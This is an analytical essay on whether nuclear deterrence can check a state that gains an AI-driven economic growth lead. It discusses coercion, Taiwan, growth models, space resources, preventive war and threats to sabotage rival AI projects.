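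Schram uses the model to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully, with 30,000 troops and in about eight days, when restraint might have seemed safer. But Hungary had no nuclear weapons and the West never intervened, so the case is weak evidence about a war between two nuclear powers. The model also excludes deliberate nuclear use, and Schram leaves to future research whether a heavier first blow is itself more dangerous. Attacking quickly probably reduces the risk from accidents, but the lagging state's leaders might panic and mistake a sudden, overwhelming attack on an ally for the beginning of an attack on them.

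### What an AI-driven lead could buy

Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars even if its rival's nuclear arsenal survives, and they think it would pick such fights "with impunity". This could lead to many more wars with little increase in the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as the leading state does not invade nuclear-armed states. They cite Ukraine, where American nuclear weapons did not deter a Russian invasion.

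"Impunity" is too strong a word if Jervis is even partly right. The convention against using nuclear weapons in proxy wars developed while neither side could expect to win every such war. A lagging state that had lost three allies in five years might see less reason to respect the convention.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. The paper's examples of subnuclear superweapons include advanced drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure.

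Hendrycks and his co-authors classify a weapon by whether it can disable the victim's arsenal, but the nuclear threshold depends on how the victim responds. A country that suddenly lost its electricity, water and banking to a cyberattack would still have its nuclear-armed submarines, and its leaders might well consider using them. The attack could also disrupt military communications and look like preparation for a disarming strike. The term "subnuclear" fits drones used against an ally's army much better than it fits a cyberattack on the rival's whole economy.

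A patient leader might avoid dramatic attacks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes "salami-slicing", in which the leader builds up military and economic pressure and uses it to demand one concession at a time. The leader could also sabotage the rival's industry and military research through individually deniable attacks, so that its lead keeps growing.

Suppose that any armed resistance carries at least a 3 percent risk of nuclear war, and that a 3 percent risk amounts to an expected loss of 30 units for the lagging state. If the leading state demands something worth 20 units, the lagging state does better to give in. After ten such demands it has lost 200 units, the value of a province it would have fought to keep, even though no single demand was worth resisting.

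The strategy is less reliable if the lagging state recognizes it. If that state expects nine more demands after the first, the total at stake is 200 units, and it should resist at once. The leader would have to make its demands look unrelated or space them years apart. The leader should also expect firmer resistance to any concession that would make the next one easier to extract, such as a limit on submarine patrols.

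Another difficulty, according to the essay, is that nobody can reliably predict when a demand will provoke a nuclear response. Leaders react to threats to their regime, domestic politics and insults to their personal honour, and they may tolerate a great deal before responding violently to something minor. The essay suggests that the leading state would need AI that can simulate or manipulate the rival's decision-makers, but that the rival's own AI advisers would probably limit manipulation. A lagging state with poor AI would have less of this protection.

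### Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as Chinese territory. The United States sells Taiwan arms and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island.

Suppose first that the United States has ten times China's output. It could give Taiwan enough missiles, mines and drones to sink an invasion fleet, and build enough ships to keep supplies moving through a blockade. Taiwan's present position would become much more secure, and Washington would hardly need to mention nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a more ambitious policy, in which the United States uses overwhelming conventional strength and sophisticated propaganda to convince China's elite that China could not win a war over Taiwanese independence.

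China's nuclear threshold probably lies between these two policies. Chinese leaders could accept a stronger Taiwan while still hoping for eventual unification. Formal independence would end that hope, and they might fear that it would also end their rule. American strikes on mainland missile bases would be even more dangerous, since China might mistake them for an attack on its nuclear forces. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning a conventional war, China would have to value the outcome more than nine times as much as the United States does to prevail in a contest of nuclear risk. That seems possible for formal independence, since American presidents have accepted Taiwan's lack of it for decades. It seems less likely for Taiwan's existing autonomy, which Washington has more reason to defend.

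Now suppose China has the tenfold lead. It could build enough ships, drones and missiles to seize Taiwan before American reinforcements crossed the Pacific. It could also move gradually, first inspecting cargo ships bound for Taiwan, then occupying a small outlying island, then restricting fuel imports. At each stage the United States would have to decide whether to risk its own cities over a limited change. Goldstein and Salib's doubts about American nuclear threats over the South China Sea would apply to most of these steps.

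The American threshold might depend more on what China attacked besides Taiwan. Strikes on bases in Guam or Japan could kill thousands of Americans, and attacks on satellites that warn of missile launches could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. China would have good reason to avoid these targets and leave Washington to fire first. But Taiwan may matter more to a lagging United States than in the past. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the island as central to the production of AI chips, and a government trying to catch up in AI might see losing Taiwan as permanent defeat.

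China therefore seems to have more to gain from a growth lead than the United States does, because a lead could bring Taiwan under Beijing's control, whereas an American lead would mostly protect the existing arrangement.

The two governments could not know where the threshold lay in either case. Each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve beforehand, so its public statements reveal little. Its leaders may not know their own limits either, because these could depend on how many people had died, what happened first and whether the government expected to survive a retreat. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners could not be certain that the pledge would hold during a failed invasion. Chinese planners would have as much trouble judging whether an American president meant to abandon Taiwan or had not decided.

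### Lowering the threshold

The main objection to this argument is that the lagging state can lower its nuclear threshold. NATO faced a similar problem in the 1950s. According to Kapur, the United States stationed troops in Europe as a "trip wire" and deployed tactical nuclear weapons there, so that a Soviet invasion would automatically involve American forces and might escalate without a deliberate decision in Washington. A state falling behind in AI could do the same to protect its allies.

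It could also give up some control over its weapons. Goldstein and Salib suggest it might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. They consider all these measures extremely dangerous.

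Powell's second result suggests that if the lagging state makes escalation more likely, it discourages large attacks but encourages the leading state to choose smaller ones. Raising the risk may also weaken the lagging state's own will to fight. Schram shows that added nuclear risk can make deterrence harder when neither side values the territory very highly, because the defender bears the risk too.

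Suppose the lagging state has a 30 percent chance of winning a conventional war. Each side would lose 5 units in a conventional war and 1,000 in a nuclear war. The lagging state values its province at 200 and an ally at 60, while the leader values them at 20 and 10. At first, a conventional war has a 0.4 percent chance of becoming nuclear. The leader expects to gain 5 units by fighting for the province and to lose 2 by fighting for the ally. The lagging state would defend both, so the leader attacks only the province.

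The lagging state then delegates launch authority, and the chance of nuclear war rises to 2 percent. The leader now expects to lose 11 units by attacking the province, so it stops. But the lagging state would expect to lose 7 by defending the ally. The leader knows this and takes the ally without a fight. Delegation has protected the more valuable province but led to the loss of the ally.

Powell's defender avoids this problem because it can choose how much risk to add in each dispute. Delegation sets much of the risk in advance, for every dispute at once. A trip wire is more selective, since a government can choose which countries to place troops in, but the leader may respond with pressure that avoids the troops. A dead hand is even less useful against small demands. Its designers can make it react to nuclear explosions or the loss of contact with the capital, but they could hardly trust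 it to judge whether something like a cargo inspection justified nuclear war.

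## Growth models and the size of a possible AI lead

The examples so far have assumed that the leading state has ten times its rival's output. Economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, so a smaller lead would never grow into one this large. The research organisation Forethought argues that advanced AI could make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, which would widen a modest lead. At present, a country gains little from building more factories than it can staff. Once AI and robots can do almost all work, a country can manufacture its workforce too, and use the extra output to build still more chips and robots.

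### The growth equation

Forethought illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation assumes that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. When output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. Output eventually becomes infinite, which cannot happen in a real economy, so the equation can only describe the approach to some limit that it leaves out.

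Suppose the leading state starts with an output of 30 and the lagging state with 20, and k is 1/600.

| Year | Leading state's output | Lagging state's output | Ratio | Leading state's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 | 20% |
| 19 | 600 | 55 | 11 to 1 | 100% |
| 19.98 | 30,000 | 60 | about 500 to 1 | 5,000% |

The gap takes almost 19 years to reach tenfold. It then grows from 11:1 to about 500:1 in less than a year, faster than any country can build a missile submarine or any other large weapons system. A lagging state that waited for a tenfold gap before strengthening its arsenal would be too late. But the leading state would also have trouble using its new wealth at first, because little of it would have been turned into weapons yet.

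In this example the lagging state is always ten years behind, but the amount the leader can do in that time changes. Forethought makes the same point with more familiar growth rates. If two economies grow at 3 percent a year and one is 50 percent larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other. The size of a growth lead therefore depends on the length of the head start and on how quickly the economies double.

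### Objections to the outgrowing argument

The equation assumes no trade, no technological diffusion and no physical limits. Trade matters because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a trading bloc, the equation implies that it would at first grow three times as fast as the United States alone. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

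Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, and notes that Britain's share of world output once rose eightfold. A similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the United States above 70 percent of world output. The comparison is weak, though, because Britain started at only about 1 percent and took from 1500 to 1900 to reach 8 percent. An alliance is more likely to reach that share. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce slightly more than half of world output, so the alliance would need to keep almost every member.

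No country is self-sufficient. American chip production depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them from scratch would take years. Forethought considers a scenario in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader keeps its share of the total, and might accept a temporary loss or withdraw from trade gradually. But if both outputs fell to a third and the equation still held, both growth rates would also fall to a third. The leader would need three times as long to reach any given ratio of outputs, and the lagging state could use that time to build submarines. The losses might also be unequal, since a country that depended on foreign chip machines could lose more than its rival.

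Forethought is least sure about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, and buy its robots and take them apart. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by, say, helping German manufacturers build advanced robots in Germany. To keep its lead, Washington would have to forbid many such deals. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, or an American-led bloc might extend its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a bloc would probably exclude Russia and China, the two rivals best able to retaliate.

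Diffusion also takes time. If AI made invention a hundred times faster in the leading state while engineers elsewhere still needed a year to reverse-engineer an imported robot, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. A follower can keep up by copying only if it has good AI too, so the objection that copying will erode the lead is much stronger when the gap between the two countries' models is small.

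The last objection is that a successful bloc would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to an alliance, whose smaller members would give up trade for a lead that Washington might later keep for itself.

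Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. It adds that the leader might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space.

### How fast factories could multiply

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly a real economy could double, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and chips and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He finds that output could double in about a year, or in under two years when he allows for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out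 equipment because there would be nobody to run extra machines.

Binder assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work. He expects the first doubling to take several years because the economy would start with few robots and a shortage of machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Other estimates of the later stage range from similar to much faster. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double and tentatively suggests about a year for early self-replicating robots. It also estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers, through better-run organisations, more productive workers and more people in manual jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers doubling times of months possible, because a robot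 that earned back its price in under six months would attract heavy investment. As a limiting case, it points to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than two days, although duckweed, unlike robots, can reproduce without a chip factory.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest constraint on making more is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable gear went into a humanoid, current gear production would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work,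 so even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small part of it.

These figures are compatible with Binder's because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Binder also expects only tens of millions of robots within the first few years. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is less optimistic and expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. In all these accounts, the lagging state would have at least a few years when the leader's factories were visible but the leader's economy was not yet overwhelming.

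### Why most economists expect less

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the computer arrived. The economist Charles Jones explains this with "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else improves. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

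A standard production function gives the same result. If AI makes a share s of inputs unlimited and the rest stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. With s at 0.5 and σ at 0.2, the factor is 1.19. Making 95 percent of inputs unlimited would only about double output. But if σ is 0.5, the same 95 percent would raise output twentyfold, so the size of the lead is very sensitive to a number that economists can estimate only from past technologies.

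Binder rejects the assumption that the remaining inputs stay fixed. If people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer if the bottleneck is labour, but less convincing if it is planning permission or an experiment that takes two years to run.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds weak links into a model based on American economic history. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes in the model don't become infinite until around 2060. These results are preliminary. The historical data come partly from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

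Some economists' models produce explosive growth much sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in that simulation becomes infinite within six years. Trammell and Korinek review the literature and find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds that output becomes infinite only when the economy both automates and accumulates machines and other capital. Robots and factories may therefore matter more for a growth lead than better AI researchers.

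Most economists still expect little change in growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was 2.5 percent annual growth. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

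If one country grew at 3.5 percent a year and its rival at 2.5 percent, its economy would grow about 25 percent relative to the rival's by 2050. At 7 percent against 2.5 percent, a tenfold lead would take about 54 years, long enough for the lagging state to replace its entire nuclear arsenal. On these forecasts, a tenfold lead is unlikely between states that start out equal.

The economists in this survey had to assume very capable robots and still forecast modest growth, so Binder's complaint that economists avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable doesn't apply to them. Their reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and war. Most of these are better reasons to expect a delay than to expect growth of 3.5 percent two decades after robots have learned to do nearly all industrial work. But a delay still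 matters, because it gives the lagging state time to copy the leader or protect its arsenal.

### The gap at the end of 2026

No country is close to half of world output. Forethought puts the United States at about 25 percent and China at about 20 percent. Their AI models are months apart. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the best public models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

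The true gap could be larger, because American companies may have stronger models they haven't released. But open weights also help states with little AI industry. Russia can download Kimi as easily as anyone else, though it needs the chips to run it.

The next table shows how large a growth lead each head start would produce if the lagging state followed the same path later. The lead is expressed as a ratio, equal to 2 raised to the power of (head start ÷ doubling time).

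| Head start | Output doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 7 months | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 years | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a tenfold lead requires a head start of about three years and four months. The current gap in AI models is far too short to produce such a lead, unless the leader can lengthen it or the economy doubles every few months.

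Computing power is the most likely way to extend an AI lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run roughly seven times as many AI workers as China. It could also try to keep that ratio high by restricting chip exports.

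Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. A seven-month American lead in AI could therefore disappear before the first new American factory was finished. Converting existing car plants would take only six to ten months and would narrow the gap, but the United States has a limited number of them. If China started mass production 15 months before the United States and output doubled every year in both countries, China would produce about 2.4 times as many robots and have the growth lead despite being behind in AI.

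## What nuclear threats protect and what they leave open

A state can gain a growth lead without taking anything from its rival. In the growth-equation example, the lagging state is never invaded and its output rises from 20 to 55 over 19 years, but its share of the two countries' combined output falls from 40 percent to about 8 percent. If nuclear deterrence protects only what a state already holds, it could work perfectly without stopping this decline in share.

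### Why growth is hard to deter

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence mainly by who has to act first. Deterring is like laying a minefield and waiting while the opponent decides whether to walk into it. The minefield shows where the forbidden ground begins. The threatened harm can far exceed the value of what the state is protecting, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

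To compel an opponent, a state usually has to start doing harm and continue until the opponent gives way. It also has to set a deadline, explain how much compliance is enough, and convince the opponent that no further demand will follow. Schelling thought a very large bomb is a poor tool for this because the opponent won't believe the threat until the bomb goes off, and by then the damage is done.

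A lagging state would have to compel a leader whose economy is already growing to slow down. It would have to name a growth rate it could tolerate, set a date for reaching it, and find a way to measure compliance. It could pick a limit on the leader's output, such as twice its own, but the leader would approach that limit through millions of decisions by firms and households. Each step, such as building ten more robot factories, would seem too small to justify a nuclear war.

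A nuclear threat can still deter some uses of the new wealth. The lagging state can set a maximum number of missile interceptors for the leading state, or demand that it keep submarine-detecting sensors out of a particular stretch of sea. A state that breaks such limits does so deliberately, and its rival can usually see it happening. But the leading state could still become a hundred times richer while respecting them.

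### From the homeland to future output

Schelling proposed the national border as a rough guide to which threats are believable. A state hardly needs to say that it will defend its homeland. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first calculated whether it was worth it. A lagging state with a secure arsenal can make this threat against a leading state of any size. It can probably protect its regime in the same way, since the people who control the weapons would be fighting for their own survival.

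Allied territory is harder to protect than a state's own, as NATO found in the 1950s. A government has to make its promise to fight for an ally believable, sometimes by removing its own means of retreat. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland from which they could hardly retreat under fire. A lagging state could commit itself this way to only a few allies.

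Existing trade has even less protection, because the leader can withhold goods without using force. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left Italy, and the army withdrew. Schelling considered this kind of pressure safe because it was not quite hostile enough to provoke a fight. France had no nuclear weapons then, but they would have been of little use against an ally that had only stopped sending supplies. A leading state that refused to sell its best chips and robots would be applying similar pressure. A naval blockade of food and fuel would be more dangerous because it could eventually bring down the lagging state's government. But the shortages would worsen gradually, so the lagging state would struggle to decide when they justified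 nuclear war.

Nuclear threats only partly protect access to the sea and to orbit. Sinking a merchant ship or destroying a satellite is clearly an attack, but most such attacks would be too small for a nuclear threat to be believable. The exceptions are attacks on what the arsenal depends on. A state might well risk nuclear war to protect the route its missile submarines take to the open ocean or the satellites that warn it of an attack. The state with the growth lead could avoid these and still crowd out its rival by filling the most useful orbits first or building most of the world's merchant ships.

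Nobody owns the resources of the Moon and the asteroids, so the lagging state has no possession there to defend. Its future share of world output is even harder to protect with a nuclear threat, because that share is only a forecast. A government that came close to nuclear war over either would be risking its cities for wealth it has never had.

### Resources in space

These unprotected resources could eventually be worth far more than everything on Earth. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials did not run short, a country that could harness the rest might increase output about a billionfold. A lagging state could then keep all its territory and still control a negligible part of the economy.

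Claims to space resources could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader grows to 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Its technology eventually reaches physical limits, and other countries catch up. But if countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output while the leader was ahead, the leader still holds 90 percent of them.

Forethought is unsure whether a country with a smaller lead, such as 60 percent of world output, could take more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources or only 60 percent. Arriving first might be a large advantage, since early mines and solar collectors could supply the material for later ones. Other countries might see this coming and try to stop the leader. Forethought suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Those countries would then keep their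 homelands, which their nuclear weapons already protected, and give up nearly everything else.

Any large version of this plan is a long way off. To intercept as much sunlight as the Earth does, collectors at the Earth's distance from the sun would need an area of about 127 million square kilometres, not much less than the Earth's total land area. Rivals would see construction on that scale long before the leader finished it, but it is less clear whether they could call it illegal.

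Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Article I leaves all countries free to explore and use them. Governments disagree about whether a country that mines the Moon is using it or appropriating it. One principle proposed in United Nations talks would resolve this in the miners' favor by stating that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists it among the proposals that members had not agreed on by October 2025. The working group hopes to agree on recommended principles by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

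The United States and China are competing to build bases near the Moon's south pole, as International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* (2026) reports. Seventy countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which set practical expectations for lunar missions. But Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that the accords are not binding and that neither they nor the 1967 treaty created a body to enforce the rules.

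An agreed quota on extraction would help a lagging state more than the present treaty does, because it would set a clear limit that the lagging state could threaten to enforce. Under the present rules, the leading state could take enormous quantities of material and deny that it had appropriated anything.

### Attacking what the leader builds in space

The lagging state might not need a nuclear threat to stop the leader in space. Satellites follow predictable paths, large solar collectors would be fragile, and early mining sites would depend on deliveries from Earth. An attack on unmanned equipment would kill nobody, so the leader would have less reason to retaliate against a city. A threat to destroy a collector is therefore more credible than a threat to destroy the country that launched it.

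Attacking the leader's equipment in space would be most useful early on. Once the leader's factories there could repair themselves and make replacements, the lagging state would have to keep destroying equipment faster than a much larger economy could produce it. Mines on distant asteroids might take months or years to reach. The most vulnerable targets, the launch sites, are on the leader's territory, where an attack would carry the same nuclear risks as any attack on a homeland. Fighting in orbit could also destroy the lagging state's own satellites.

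Nuclear threats could still deter a country that had most of its factories in space. Even if 99 percent of its output came from there, its president would be risking the lives of the people at home, probably including the president's own family. Some people expect such a country to be hard to deter because a nuclear attack on its homeland would do little damage to its economy, but deterrence has never depended mainly on factories.

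Suppose a nuclear war would destroy things the leader values at 1,000 units, with industry making up 200 and people, cities and government the other 800. Moving all the industry into space cuts the loss to 800. If the leader values a disputed province at 20 units, the highest risk of war it would accept to take the province rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent. To make retaliation tolerable, the leader would also have to move most of its population, which would take much longer than moving machines. The leader could threaten its rival's second strike sooner by spending its wealth from space on sensors and interceptors, but it would then be defeating the arsenal rather than just moving its own assets out of range.

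### Acting before the decline

A lagging state that foresees all this has a reason to act while it is still strong. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats preventive war as a commitment problem. Both states would do better with a peaceful settlement than with a war, but nothing would hold the rising state to a promise not to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". Fearon cites Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. He thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

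Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the rising state's chance of winning if the declining state waits. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

or, equivalently, when Δ is greater than d/(1 − d). The levels of destruction in this table are invented.

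| Kind of conflict | Value destroyed (d) | Shift in the odds needed to justify fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strikes | 2% | 2 percentage points |
| Short conventional war | 10% | 11 percentage points |
| Long conventional war | 30% | 43 percentage points |
| Nuclear war | 50% or more | Impossible |

A state's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so no decline is large enough to justify a war that is certain to destroy half of what the states are fighting over. The danger of escalation also discourages smaller wars. If a short conventional war had a one-in-five chance of turning into a nuclear war that destroyed everything, the expected share destroyed would rise from 10 to 28 percent, and the shift in the chance of winning needed to justify the war would rise from 11 to 39 points. Limited strikes look very attractive under Powell's formula, but it assumes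 that winning a war settles the dispute permanently. If a strike only delayed the leader, each repeated strike would have to gain enough to justify the damage it caused.

According to Powell, even without a sudden shift, a state may also attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose that the lagging state's output stays constant and it discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Spending 2 percent of output on its deterrent forever is equivalent to losing two-thirds of one year's output today. If the leader's growth pushed that spending to 20 percent, the equivalent loss would be almost seven years' output. That still might not justify a nuclear war, but it could make sabotage or a limited conventional attack seem worthwhile.

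A gradual decline in a state's relative power may not lead to war. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that provides military power. As long as each gain changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger state keeps taking a little more and the weaker one never fights. War becomes possible if a single gain, such as control of a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Most mining sites in space would be like ordinary territory, each adding only a little to the leader's military power. But an armed network in orbit that could shoot down every rival launch would shift the odds abruptly, giving the lagging state much more reason to fight before the leader completed it.

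Ordinary growth may rarely cause power shifts this large. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment is hard to detect, a state may try to finish it in secret, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. An AI-driven growth lead would combine visible growth with hidden military uses. A rival could count the robot factories but might not know whether next year's robots would assemble cars or search for submarines.

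The lagging state has options short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether its rival is hostile. Limited containment makes it less rewarding for a hostile rival to feign friendliness, so the declining state can learn more from genuine cooperation and need not attack even when the power shift is large. This works only if the state has time to learn, and it would have very little in the last year of the growth-equation example.

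Good intentions today also would not bind a future government. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The leading state might offer to share its gains, but the lagging state would want a stronger guarantee than a promise.

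### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to use AI to gain dominance, a threat that is easier to believe than nuclear war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might begin by spying on the project and covertly corrupting its training runs. It could then openly attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons, and eventually with missiles. The leading state could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers and disloyal employees could still cause damage.

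If threats of sabotage worked, a lagging state could deter the leader from developing the technology behind a growth lead. The lagging state's nuclear weapons would also help, by discouraging retaliation rather than by threatening to punish growth. The leader would hesitate to answer a cyberattack by bombing a state that could destroy its cities.

However, the proposal is poorly suited to limiting ordinary growth. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from "acceptable use", and to spare data centres that merely run consumer services. A growth lead comes largely from ordinary uses of AI, such as designing products and running factories. Once its models could operate robot factories well, the leading state might outgrow its rival without training another model. To prevent this, the lagging state would have to attack the leader's civilian economy, which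 would look much more like the start of a war than attacking a destabilizing AI project would.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests the proposal in a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

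- China expects American superintelligence to remove its regime or end its status as a great power (70 percent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out effective attacks and the United States refuses to back down. By these numbers, the threat is only about one and a half times as likely to lead to American restraint as to a dangerous confrontation. The estimates are rough, but they don't support Hendrycks and his co-authors' view that MAIM is already the default.

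A six-month delay could erase most of a small lead. If output doubled every year, a seven-month head start would produce a lead of 1.5 to 1, and losing six of those months would cut it to 1.06 to 1. With a two-year head start, the same delay would cut the lead only from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. Repeated sabotage could cause a longer delay, but each attack would give the leader another reason to retaliate or to disperse its computers.

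Delaney sees the lack of a clear red line as a major weakness. The United States could expand its computing capacity a little at a time, so that no single data centre justified an attack. But an unclear red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, yet it would probably intrude more often if it knew nobody would shoot. China could also show the United States what it objects to by starting with small cyberattacks and escalating gradually.

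The most believable attacks are also likely to be the least effective. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but an American company might recover from one in weeks. Missile strikes could delay the company much longer. But China apparently has no way to hit the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were not nuclear, so Washington might have to decide how to respond without knowing what the missiles carried. China could also explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks this could set AI back by years, but it would be an act of nuclear war.

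The United States might try to remove China's motive instead. Delaney suggests that it could forbid its AI systems to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any new AI built without the same rule. This would partly address Fearon's commitment problem if China could verify the rule and trust that no later US government would find a way around it. The rule would protect China's regime but not its share of future growth.

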